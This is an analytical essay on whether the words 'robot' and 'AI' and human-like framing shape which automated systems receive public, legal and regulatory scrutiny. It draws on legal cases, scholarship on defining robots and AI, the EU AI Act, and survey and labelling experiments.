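# How the labels "robot" and "AI" affect which automated systems get safety scrutiny

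## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Governments, journalists and the public watch some automated systems closely and pay little attention to others. How closely they watch does not obviously match how freely a system acts or how much damage it could do. One possible explanation is that the words "robot" and "AI", together with a human-like face or voice, draw attention that equally dangerous software in a trading firm or a refinery does not get. This is an empirical claim, and there are other serious explanations to test it against.

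One example is Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American firm Agility Robotics. By October 2026, it had moved more than 100,000 totes (storage bins) at a Georgia warehouse of the logistics company GXO, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). Suppose Agility also gave it a voice to say good morning to the staff. A second, hypothetical example is a trading firm's program that sends thousands of buy and sell orders a minute to a stock exchange. It has no body, and no person approves the individual orders.

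Which automated systems get more scrutiny depends on whether scrutiny means public attention, coverage by a law, or the strictness of the duties the law imposes. Public attention includes news coverage, worry in surveys, and time in parliamentary hearings. Coverage and strictness are separate because a law can cover a chatbot but require only that its maker give users a notice. A talking robot probably gets far more public attention than other automated systems, but the order may well be reversed on the two legal measures. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standards specific to the robotics industry. Its *Robotics* page refers instead to general rules on guarding machines and cutting off their power during maintenance, and to voluntary industry standards. Securities regulators, by contrast, hold automated trading to detailed rules that never mention AI.

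### The vocabulary

Automation is the use of technology to do a task with little or no human involvement. The technology follows a set of instructions called an algorithm. An engineer can write the instructions by hand, such as a rule that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank passes a limit. In machine learning, the engineer instead collects examples and runs a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the output fits the examples. Someone can usually work out afterwards why a hand-written rule closed the valve, but often nobody can explain a trained model's output in the same way. The choice of technique doesn't determine how much a system may do on its own. For example, a hand-written rule can close the valve when nobody is in the control room, while a trained model may only draft a letter for someone to sign.

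People disagree about what counts as a "robot". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. Members of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) use ISO's vocabulary when they compile their statistics. The definition doesn't require arms, legs or a face. The engineer Michael Milford first told a Vice reporter that any machine counts if it can sense its surroundings, think and act. He noticed that this included air conditioners and added that the acting must be physical or mechanical, though an air conditioner arguably still qualifies. Jamie Haines of the Canadian union Unifor told the same reporter that a robot has several moving arms and stands behind fencing, so an unmanned vehicle isn't one. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog advised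 against defining the term at all. The association with a human form dates from the word's origin in a 1920 Czech play about artificial humanoid workers.

The label "AI" is even more ambiguous. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) points out that technical experts, policymakers, journalists and the public often mean different things by it. A survey respondent who worries about AI making decisions may be imagining a general intelligence rather than the statistical models that organisations mostly use. The same product can also have several names. In *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?*, Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chat program that people call a chat bot, a chat software program or a chat AI. The EU AI Act's legal definition of "AI system" centres on the capacity to infer from input how to generate outputs, but people don't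 follow that definition in everyday speech.

Anthropomorphic framing means describing or designing a system as if it had human traits, such as thinking, wanting or having a face. The difference in wording can be slight. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) prepared two versions of a sentence about large language models, the models behind chatbots. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other replaced that phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". A humanoid robot is anthropomorphic in design even if its maker describes it in purely technical terms.

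That leaves autonomy, which is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) calls nearly the same idea "decision autonomy". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) adds that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise with capability. A crude script that runs unattended all night can be more autonomous than a very capable model that needs permission at every step.

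*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates autonomy on a six-level scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. It runs from A.0, a system that can act only as its principal (the person or group in charge of it) dictates, to A.5, a system that performs every task without oversight. A second scale rates efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Systems with the same autonomy can differ in efficacy. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools both get A.3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets only E.1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game, while Claude gets E.3. A Waymo driverless car gets A.4 and E.4. ChatGPT-3.5, at A.2, was the least autonomous of the four and probably the most talked about.

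Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into simulated ones, mediated ones (where a system affects the outside world only through human intermediaries) and physical ones (where it handles tangible objects). The trading program places its own orders and fits none of these categories, because the market is real, no human stands in between, and nothing tangible moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do distinguish a financial adviser that can only recommend trades from one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. Still, anyone who ranks systems by physical presence puts robots near the top before counting any harm.

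### Four systems, four properties

The table compares four systems by human likeness, autonomy, technique and possible harm.

| System | Human likeness | Autonomy | Technique | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | High: a name, a personality, conversation | Low: mostly replies when a user writes | Machine learning | Emotional dependence, dangerous advice, across many users at once |
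| Trading program | None | High: sends orders without approval | Hand-written rules, machine learning or both | Large losses within minutes, disorder in a market |
| Chemical plant emergency shutdown | None | High for its one task: acts when a reading passes a limit | Usually hand-written logic | Fire, explosion or toxic release if it fails |
| Driverless taxi | Low: a car that does a human driver's job | High within its service area | Machine learning with hand-written rules | Deaths and injuries on the road |

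A reader who knows a system's entry in one column cannot infer its entries in the others. The shutdown system has the plainest technique and no human traits, yet its failure could kill more people in an afternoon than a taxi could. It and the trading program are examples of embedded automation, meaning control or decision software inside a larger plant or business process. People don't usually sell or discuss such software as AI. The companion chatbot is nearly the opposite of these two systems. Because the four systems were hand-picked, they can show only that the properties can occur separately, not how often they do.

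The shutdown system's autonomy is open to dispute. It would probably sit at A.1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it performs a single automated task. They suggest that periodic review may be enough at that level, where actions are predictable. Someone who thinks of autonomy as breadth of tasks will call the system barely autonomous. But the sense that matters here is acting without approval, and nobody approves the shutdown when it happens, because waiting for approval would defeat the purpose. In that sense the system is as autonomous as anything in the table, though only over a narrow range.

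### Who gets scrutinised, and why

If scrutiny depended only on autonomy and possible harm, the shutdown system and the trading program would rank high in all three senses of scrutiny, and a polite machine that carries boxes would rank well below them. This ranking is the benchmark, and four competing explanations could account for departures from it.

The question comes from a suspicion that human likeness increases the scrutiny a machine gets. On this view, people react to a face, a voice or talk of what a machine "wants", and lawmakers respond to that public reaction. If so, describing the same machine in different words should change how much it concerns people, a humanoid should attract more scrutiny than a plain machine doing the same job, and some laws should impose duties because of human-like features themselves. Driverless taxis don't fit this view well, because they get plenty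 of press but look like cars. Taking a human driver's place could be counted as a kind of likeness, but defining likeness that broadly would make the hypothesis almost impossible to disprove.

Novelty is the second candidate. A Mercatus Center issue paper credits Peter Huber, a lawyer and engineer who wrote about US risk regulation in 1983, with showing that regulatory programs fall disproportionately on new technologies, even where these would replace riskier old ones. The paper argues for lighter burdens on innovation, so its claim of a "growing consensus" behind this view warrants some caution. Novelty is also one of many factors in a chart from Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), reproduced in Sacramento State's *Honors 101* course notes. The chart sorts hazards by whether the risk is new or old, known or unknown to those exposed, voluntary or not, and whether people dread it. Attention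 to new things is not necessarily a mistake, since *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that innovation can create new or greater risks and blur the legal categories that existing rules depend on.

Novelty affects scrutiny of AI partly through the name. Once a technique becomes reliable and familiar, people tend to stop calling it AI, a pattern known as the AI effect. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it relied on brute force rather than understanding. Reading printed text and recognising speech were also once core problems of AI and are now seen as ordinary engineering. Some philosophers think such reclassification reflects a real distinction rather than bias. The trend can also reverse. Researchers avoided the term during the lean periods known as AI winters, but marketers now use it freely. If novelty drives scrutiny, scrutiny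 should be strongest early and fade as a technique becomes familiar, even where the risk stays the same or grows as more people depend on it. A rule that applied only to what people currently call AI would stop covering older techniques as they lost the label, even if its wording never changed.

Lawmakers may instead be reacting mostly to past disasters. If so, rules should cluster in the years after an accident and address how that accident happened, and a system that has never failed in public should get little scrutiny, whatever harm it could do. The strength of the reaction need not match the size of the disaster. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) set out to explain why risks that experts rate as minor often cause strong public concern and large effects on society and the economy. Its framework links the technical assessment of a risk with the psychology,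 sociology and culture of how people perceive it. Including these factors makes the disaster explanation more realistic but harder to test, because an observer can no longer use the death toll alone to predict which accidents should have led to rules.

The best explanation of where legal duties fall may be that some industries already have a regulator and others don't. Huber's survey shows how finely American regulation was divided. The Environmental Protection Agency handled the hazards of generating electricity from coal or oil, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled those of nuclear generation. Consumer products had their own commission, and separate statutes covered household poisons, mine safety, gas pipelines, flammable fabrics and lead paint. If this explanation is right, the same software should face heavy duties in one industry and almost none in another. A product with no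 existing regulator, such as a companion chatbot, should stay unregulated until someone writes a new law, which may well have "AI" in its title because no industry's name would fit.

More than one of these four explanations could be true. Human likeness could determine which systems get headlines while the presence of a regulator determines which get legal duties, which is a good reason to keep the three senses of scrutiny separate. Industry lobbying can act through any of the four. A firm may emphasize a robot's human charm to customers and downplay it to legislators. Established companies may press for strict rules on a new rival, resist rules after an accident, or ask to stay with a regulator they know. Because lobbying can push for more scrutiny or less, it predicts little by itself, but it can change the outcome the other causes would have produced.

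### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments come closest to isolating the effect of a word. Hou and colleagues gave US adults seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or plain wording with the same substance, and asked about their views before and after. With 815 usable responses, they found that the wording had little or no immediate effect. A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI and did change its views, so the method could detect a shift. This is real evidence against the simplest version of the human-likeness explanation. But the study measured opinions minutes after reading, on responsibility for harm, loss of human control, replacement of workers, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Such opinions are far removed from how statutes are written. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that effects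 might build up over repeated exposure.

Legal texts show exactly which systems a law covers and what duties it imposes, but seldom why. OSHA's lack of a robotics standard could reflect neglect, or a sound judgment that a machine that crushes hands needs a guard whatever it is called. Hearings and official explanations help somewhat, though the reasons lawmakers give in public are not always their actual reasons.

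Comparing real cases shows actual outcomes but makes their causes hard to separate. Boston Dynamics makes a warehouse robot called Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base that looks nothing like a person. Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, eight times the number of totes in Digit's Georgia milestone, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). If a count of news stories showed that Digit gets far more attention per item moved, its human shape would explain that, but so would a more active publicity department or its novelty, since humanoids are newer to paid warehouse work. The effects of shape and novelty may become easier to separate over time. GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials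 succeed, as Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes. As humanoids become common, attention per robot should fall if novelty is the cause, but hold up much better if the cause is their human shape.

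## Legal arguments for and against regulating by category

A category-based safety rule covers systems that belong to a named kind of technology, such as "AI system". A function-based rule covers systems because of what they do or the hazard they control, whatever technique they use. For example, a law that made banks keep records of every AI system they use would be category-based. If it instead required records of every automatic loan refusal, it would be function-based and would cover both a trained model and a ten-line script. Several legal scholars think it is a mistake to let a label decide which systems a law covers, as category-based rules do, though their reasons partly conflict.

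### Courts and the word "robot"

American courts were deciding what counts as a robot long before legislatures took up AI. In *Robots in American Law* (2016), the law professor Ryan Calo examined half a century of these cases. According to Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, he and his research assistants went through thousands of cases that mentioned "robot" or a similar term and chose nine for close study. In many of the others, the robot was incidental. Calo's summary for Robohub, *What the past of robotics law says about its future* (2016), mentions a robotic lawnmower that injured a cameraman on a film set, but a falling stage light would have raised much the same legal issue.

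In other cases the outcome depended on what a robot is. In 1958 an importer disputed the tariff on a wind-up metal toy invoiced as a "Mechanical Walking Robot". The customs collector had charged 50 percent, but the rate for figures of "animate objects" was 35 percent, and the importer's lawyer argued that a robot is a kind of synthetic man. In *Marx v. United States*, Chief Judge Oliver consulted two dictionaries, concluded that a robot is not a living thing, and upheld the higher rate. In a later customs case, *Lewis Galoob Co. v. United States*, the court held that even a human face could not make a toy robot animate.

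In 1987, a Maryland court had to decide whether a state tax on food sold "where there is furnished a performance" applied to Chuck E. Cheese restaurants, where life-sized mechanical puppets sang and danced (Calo, 2017, *Robots as Legal Metaphors*). The court reasoned that a performance leaves room for spontaneous human flaws, and that a pre-programmed machine has no skill and can't make that kind of mistake. It concluded that the puppets weren't performing, so the tax didn't apply.

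The third dispute concerned the wreck of the steamship *Central America*, nearly one and a half miles down in the Atlantic. A salvage team wanted to keep its rivals away, which normally required divers to take possession of the wreck. The team sent a robotic submarine instead. The court accepted this and devised a test for "telepossession". According to Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016), a team must locate the wreck, produce live images of it, place a robot nearby that can manipulate objects, and intend to exercise control. Unlike the tariff and tax courts, which asked what sort of thing a robot is, this court asked what the machine enabled the team to do.

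Calo concludes that judges picture a robot as a machine without discretion that does exactly what someone tells it to do. He found the same picture in cases that didn't involve actual robots, which he located by searching headnotes (short summaries of a ruling's main points) in the legal database Westlaw. In a Missouri case from 1950, a girl who couldn't drive crashed a Jeep while following a boy's directions. The court compared her to a robot and said that any negligence was the boy's. Immigration courts have also disbelieved witnesses whose testimony sounded "robotic". Calo worries that judges will apply this picture to modern systems, which can behave in ways their programmers never anticipated. A judge may then look for a person who ordered the system's behavior, even if nobody did.

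The evidence for this worry is suggestive at best. Calo points out that lawyers, not judges, write the headnotes. Nine cases chosen for being interesting can't show how judges usually reason, and Calo concedes that the picture fitted most of the robots that had come before the courts. Other scholars are more hopeful. In Nextgov's *A Brief History of Robot Law* (2016), Meg Jones of Georgetown University praises some judges' grasp of technical detail, and Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami compares the process to the courts' slow adaptation to railroads and the internet.

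The three disputes also give little evidence that human likeness attracts scrutiny. None of them concerned a safety duty, and in the toy case, resembling a person would have lowered the tariff. If the judges made a mistake, it was seeing robots as too mechanical.

### The android fallacy and its limits

The law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart fear the opposite mistake. They argue that lawyers handle new technology by comparing it to something the law already covers, and that the comparison can decide the case. For example, the US Justice Department argued that an email is like a postcard, which anyone who handles it can read, rather than a sealed letter. Some courts agreed and gave email less protection from searches.

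In *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, Smart and Richards (2015) point out that most of the people who write laws about robots will not be technologists, so the way engineers talk to them will shape those laws. If engineers say that a robot "wants" or "thinks", lawmakers may come to treat it as a kind of person. Smart and Richards call this the "android fallacy", which includes the belief that humanoid robots are meaningfully different from other robots. They want the law to treat all robots as programmable tools. But they don't object to "robot" as a legal category, and they offer their own definition, "non-biological autonomous agents", as a possible basis for regulation.

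In *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), Emerson Alden and Amelia Michael of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, make a similar argument about recent US bills on humanoids. They say lawmakers should define robots by autonomy rather than body shape, because a two-armed robot on wheels can have the same security weaknesses as one on legs. The problem also affects the debate over whether robots could be legal persons, which *I, Robot?* (2024) describes as distorted by fictional machines with human bodies and human-level minds.

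Calo cites a 2011 experiment on how metaphors affect people's views on policy. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave 485 people a description of crime in an imaginary city. When the text called crime a "wild beast", 74 percent of the recommendations were for more enforcement rather than social reform, compared with 56 percent when it called crime a "virus". But Hou and colleagues found little or no immediate effect from describing AI in human-like terms, so the result for crime may not apply to machines.

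Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gives the best reply to Richards and Smart, which is that people respond to robots as if they were alive regardless of what lawyers think, and the law may have to take this into account. Her paper *Who's Johnny?* (2015) reports experiments in which lifelike movement, names and stories influenced how people evaluated a robot. She thinks the effect is harmful in some jobs and useful in others. A soldier who grows fond of a bomb-disposal robot may hesitate to send it into danger, which defeats its purpose. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) notes that soldiers have sometimes put themselves at risk to save military robots. But robots for companionship, teaching or therapy often work only if the user forms a bond with them. That bond could also let a company manipulate users or collect private information. Darling suggests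 using framing deliberately to encourage attachment where it helps and discourage it where it does harm.

Darling's argument limits where the android fallacy applies but does not refute it. A law that required safety guards only on machines with a face would make the mistake Richards and Smart describe. But if a lonely user follows a companion chatbot's bad advice because the chatbot seems to care, the harm comes partly from the human likeness, so a function-based rule against that harm would have to address the likeness too.

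Such a rule would also need to separate design from perception. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses "anthropomimesis" for human-like features that designers build in and "anthropomorphism" for human qualities that users perceive. Lawmakers can restrict human-like features, but a family may become attached to a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that has none. In that case, informing users might help more than restricting design.

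### Regulating verbs instead of nouns

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, go further than Richards and Smart and doubt that a right definition of robots or AI exists. These technologies are varied and change quickly, so any definition is likely to cover too much, cover too little or soon become irrelevant. For example, they consider the definition in a California law on social media bots broad enough to include an ordinary smartphone.

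Their main recommendation is to regulate behaviour rather than things, or "verbs, not nouns". To curb ticket scalping, for instance, a legislature could limit bulk purchases instead of banning "bots". The limit would apply equally to a program and to a group of people, and nobody would have to decide which buyers were robots.

Some rules have to distinguish machines from people, such as a duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. For these rules, Casey and Lemley propose "Turing's Razor", which means identifying robots case by case with the help of six functional criteria. They think courts are generally better placed than legislatures to do this. If a law must contain a fixed definition, they want it to be short-lived and provisional, which suggests that regulators should write it. Woodrow Hartzog takes a similar view in Stanford CIS's *The Sheer Difficulty of Defining What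 a Robot Is*. He expects much existing law to work without a standard definition, but accepts that new rules limited to certain technologies may need one.

Casey and Lemley would give the decision to the same courts whose ideas about robots Calo considers outdated. They could answer that a judge with functional criteria would reason more like the shipwreck court than the tariff court. That seems plausible, but courts would still usually rule after a dispute has arisen, while a manufacturer needs to know its duties before it builds anything.

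Regulating behaviour works better for prohibitions than for approval before sale, because a product awaiting a safety test hasn't done anything yet. The law therefore has to say which products need the test. An agency's power to act can also depend on how it classifies a product. Calo points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration could restrict delivery drones because it classed them as "aircraft", and would have had no jurisdiction if it had compared them to carrier pigeons.

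### Six requirements for a definition

Casey and Lemley reject definitions in general. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, revised 2021), the legal researcher Jonas Schuett instead derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law and good legislative practice, then checks existing definitions of AI against them.

| Requirement | What a definition must do | Origin | Do definitions of AI meet it? |
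|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leave out cases that need no regulation | Proportionality | No |
| Not under-inclusive | Include the cases that need regulation | Effectiveness | No |
| Precision | Make clear whether a given case falls under it | Legal certainty, US vagueness doctrine | No |
| Understandability | Follow ordinary language so that non-experts can apply it | Legal certainty, US vagueness doctrine | Debatable |
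| Practicability | Allow a decision with little effort, from information people usually have | Good legislative practice | Debatable |
| Flexibility | Accommodate technical progress | Good legislative practice | Yes |

Many definitions describe AI as a system that achieves goals. They include game-playing programs, which clearly need no regulation. They could also exclude a driverless car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, because it fails to achieve its goal, even though that failure is what makes it dangerous. Other definitions compare machines to human intelligence, but experts don't agree on how to define that either. Schuett adds that films and other popular images of AI may lead people to read human traits into the term.

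On flexibility he is more generous. The AI effect changes everyday speech, but a definition written into a statute can keep its meaning.

Schuett instead proposes that lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce and then name its main causes. These could be a technique such as reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error with rewards), a use such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physically interacting with the environment. For the trading program, lawmakers might name the ability to send orders without human approval, regardless of whether the program used machine learning.

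His test has weaknesses, and he admits that its verdicts are subjective. Alongside legal definitions, he examined textbook definitions, which weren't written for use in court. He included the EU's 2021 draft, but the final Act has different wording. His own proposal also depends on labels, such as "reinforcement learning", which could go out of date faster than "AI".

A defender of broad definitions can also reply that scope and duties are separate. If the heavy duties apply only to dangerous uses, it may do little harm that the law technically covers a chess program. *AI or More?*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by four Dutch lawyers and academics, takes this idea further. It complains that the EU's 2021 draft was broad enough to cover calculators, but instead of a narrower definition it proposes dropping "AI" altogether, applying the law to all digital technology, and keeping its levels of risk.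 Many more firms would then have to work out which level they belonged to.

### Does the EU AI Act follow risk?

The EU AI Act applies to a category, "AI systems", and its duties are supposed to become stricter as the risk rises. The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports the risk-based approach but argues that important parts of the Act don't follow it. In his view, a truly risk-based law weighs benefits against harms, treats techniques with similar effects alike, relies on evidence, and can change when an assessment proves wrong.

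He finds the Act weak on most of these points. It has no general step for weighing a system's benefits against its risks, whereas EU law on medical devices allows some risks if the benefits outweigh them. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it admitted that good data on harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations. Lawmakers did not explain in the Act or its accompanying documents how they chose the original list of high-risk areas.

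Ebers argues that this list is both too broad and too narrow. A tool that only finds duplicate entries in a dataset can be covered because of the sector that uses it, and its provider must then show that an exemption applies. A health-related system that could harm patients may not be subject to the high-risk duties if it doesn't legally count as a medical device.

Ebers also criticizes the Act's definition of AI. Many of the duties address the unpredictability of machine learning, but the definition also covers logic-based software, so a predictable program in a listed use can face the same duties as an unpredictable one. For general-purpose models, the Act presumes "systemic risk" once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ebers objects that the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, and says that France and Germany lobbied over the threshold to protect their own start-ups.

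Some of these criticisms are easier to answer than others. Lawmakers who wait for good statistics on a new technology may get them only after people have been hurt. A fixed list is crude, but it lets firms know in advance whether the rules apply to them, which a case-by-case assessment would not. Ebers objects both that the Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to other laws and that it duplicates existing rules on machinery and medical devices. Extending it to cars and aircraft could create more duplication. His point about predictable software is harder to answer, because there the label brings duties that the risk may not justify. Ebers thinks the Commission can fix much of this by issuing guidelines and amending the list.

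### The case for a category

Critics have shown that categories fit borderline cases badly, but function-based rules cover only the functions their drafters thought to list. A companion chatbot, for example, falls under none of the agencies and statutes in Huber's survey. A law on AI systems can cover the chatbot from the day it goes on sale, along with uses that nobody foresaw when the law was written.

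Regulating by category matters most for general-purpose models. The developer doesn't know everything its customers will do with a model, and the customers often can't inspect or change how it works. If the law attached duties only to particular uses, those duties would tend to fall on the customers, even where only the developer could fix the fault. A rule for the model itself puts the duty on the developer.

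Regulating by category also makes sense if the category's members fail in similar ways. Calo (2015) argues that robots deserve their own area of law because they combine software with the ability to do physical harm, accomplish tasks in ways nobody can anticipate, and seem to people like social actors. Only the last reason depends on human likeness. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Balkin applies the point about unpredictability to AI agents as well as robots.

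Unpredictable behaviour causes the same legal difficulty in every industry. Criminal law generally requires intent, and tort law, which covers claims for compensation, requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Calo cites an old case in which blasting frightened minks on a nearby farm into eating their young. The court held that the blasting company wasn't liable because people don't expect this sort of harm from explosions. He then imagines a car that experiments with saving energy, starts its own engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery, and kills its owner with carbon monoxide. The victim's family might find that nobody was legally at fault. Lawmakers could address this separately for cars, medical devices and household products, or once for all of them.

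Existing categories can also hide new dangers. Calo notes that the US Food and Drug Administration treated surgical robots as similar to laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, which sped up their approval. Regulators had focused on the function, which was much the same, but later incident reports indicated that the new technique could go wrong in ways that keyhole surgery generally doesn't.

The remaining argument for regulating by category is that it pools expertise. *Robots in American Law* (Strauss Center, 2016) reports that Calo has proposed a Federal Robotics Commission to bridge the gap between policymakers and scientists. Separate agencies already deal with driverless cars and drones, and without a central body each would have to find its own specialists. If few people can examine a trained model competently, it is wasteful for a dozen regulators to compete for them. However, a central body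 may know little about refineries or operating theatres, so it would still need the sector regulators.

The critics' best reply is that a system can be unpredictable whether or not anyone calls it AI. Calo himself cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms that were largely harmless individually destabilised the stock market together. Balkin also warns against treating certain features of a technology as essential, because people keep finding new ways to use it. If unpredictable behaviour is the real concern, the critics can say, the law should target it wherever it occurs.

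Defenders can answer that unpredictability is hard to measure before a product is in use, while an inspector can usually find out whether a company trained its system on data. This argument supports a category limited to trained systems much more than one that also includes predictable, hand-written software. A legislature could also use the category only to decide who must register and report incidents, and set the strictness of safety duties according to the hazard. Leaving a chemical plant's hand-written shutdown system outside the category would then do no harm, as long as the law on chemical plants covered it properly.

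## Surveys and experiments on names and human-like descriptions

Legal arguments about labels often assume that people judge a machine differently once someone calls it AI or says that it thinks. Researchers can test this by showing different people the same machine under different names or descriptions. They have found clear effects on some impressions of a machine and little or no effect on many others. They have hardly studied how strictly people think the law should treat the machine, which is the opinion that matters most here.

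### What people count as AI

A label can direct attention only to the systems that people think it covers. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults which technologies on a list use AI (*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, 2019). Most respondents picked virtual assistants and driverless cars, but most did not pick Google Search or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon, which also relied on machine learning. People tended to recognise AI in things that talk or do a person's job, but not in familiar websites.

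Those answers predate ChatGPT, but a similar gap appears in background questions that Hou and colleagues asked their American participants in 2026. About 26 percent said they interacted with AI-based systems rarely, almost never or never, yet 93 percent had used search engine results and 83 percent a social media feed. At least 19 percent of the sample must have used a search engine while reporting little or no contact with AI. The comparison is rough, because one question was about frequency and the other was about whether people had ever used something. Hou and colleagues also excluded anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course in AI, which probably widened the gap.

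This matters even if the word "AI" frightens nobody. Someone who hears that AI is dangerous, but doesn't think of a recommendation engine as AI, has no reason to worry about the recommendation engine. They are even less likely to think of the control software in a refinery. The label could therefore affect which systems get attention simply by affecting which ones come to mind.

### Who supports regulation

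*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), conducted between May and July 2023. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their average was 4.90 for government regulation that slows AI development and 4.66 for a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, both somewhat above the midpoint of 4.

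Bullock and colleagues found that age, income, ethnicity, politics and similar facts explained only 6 to 8 percent of the variation in these views between people. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI technologies raised this to between 20 and 28 percent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent. The risk measure averaged responses to four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that robots or AIs may harm future generations.

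Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. Among people who were alike on everything else in the analysis, those who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) higher on perceived risk would score about 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher on support for bans. Support was also higher among people who trusted government more and lower among people who trusted AI technologies more, but both relationships were much weaker.

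These are correlations, and the direction of cause is unclear. People who already want AI stopped may be more likely to agree that it is dangerous, and the same people gave both answers in one sitting.

The questionnaire used several names, including "AI", "robots/AIs", "chatbots" and "large language models". Bullock and colleagues see this variety as a strength because it covers different ways of thinking about the technology. But they did not assign the names at random, so the answers can't show what effect each name had. Respondents trusted robots (3.74) and chatbots (3.75) almost equally, which gives no sign that a physical body causes suspicion. They supported a ban on sentience, the capacity to feel, slightly more than a ban on superhuman intelligence (4.82 against 4.66). That might slightly support the human-likeness explanation, though the gap is small and the two statements differ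 in other ways.

A larger and newer survey had similar results on risk. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. In every country, respondents agreed on average that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, as did older, richer and better-educated people. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference, although trust had predicted support in the AIMS survey. The questions may explain this discrepancy, since agreeing that AI "requires regulation" is a much weaker position than agreeing to slow it down or ban it.

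People who knew more about AI were also more supportive of regulating it, which would be surprising if the demand for regulation came mainly from films about murderous machines. Lundgren and Tallberg counted people as knowledgeable only if they answered all three factual questions correctly, which about 23 percent did.

They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature affects the choice. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. They chose proposals meant to protect people's safety 12 percentage points more often than ones meant to promote innovation. The preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

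This similarity is a little surprising, because a weapon can kill people and a scheduling program usually can't. Perhaps respondents reacted to "AI" as a general category and paid less attention to what each system does. The experiment can't settle this, because respondents only compared one proposal for warfare with another and never had to say whether weapons deserve stricter rules than scheduling programs.

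Neither team asked a comparison group the same questions about "software" or "automated systems". Their surveys show that many people want AI regulated, but those people might want the same technology regulated just as much if it had a plainer name.

### Ten names for the same kind of system

The most direct evidence on names comes from *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022), which reports two experiments with mostly British participants. The experiments concerned systems that make decisions or help people make them. Other researchers had used at least ten names for these systems: algorithm, artificial intelligence, automated system, computer, computer program, decision support system, machine learning, robot, sophisticated statistical model and technical system.

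In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of these names without a description. They rated statements about it, such as that it has intentions or that humans can control it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "Artificial intelligence" was rated the most human-like, with an average of 2.39, and "computer" the least, with 1.65. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3, so participants mostly rejected the idea that AI has a mind, though less firmly than they did for a computer.

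The order of the other names does not fit the human-likeness explanation. "Robot" scored 1.90, about half a point below "artificial intelligence". "Decision support system" scored higher than "robot", at 2.33, although it seems the most bureaucratic name on the list. Participants found that term unfamiliar, and some may have imagined an office with people in it.

The name also affected how complex and how controllable participants thought a system was. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex (3.76) than "automated system" (3.19), "decision support system" (3.24) or "computer" (3.25), but its rating did not differ significantly from those of the other six names. They thought a computer (4.22), a robot (3.93) and a computer program (3.91) were easier to control than artificial intelligence (3.52). The name explained 14 percent of the variation in human likeness, 14 percent in controllability,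 11 percent in complexity and 44 percent in familiarity.

The same participants then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks. The system's name made no significant difference to their answers, but the task made a large one. Participants expected machines to beat people at predicting the weather and to do much worse at diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human made the names matter less, because participants thought of every system as "not a human".

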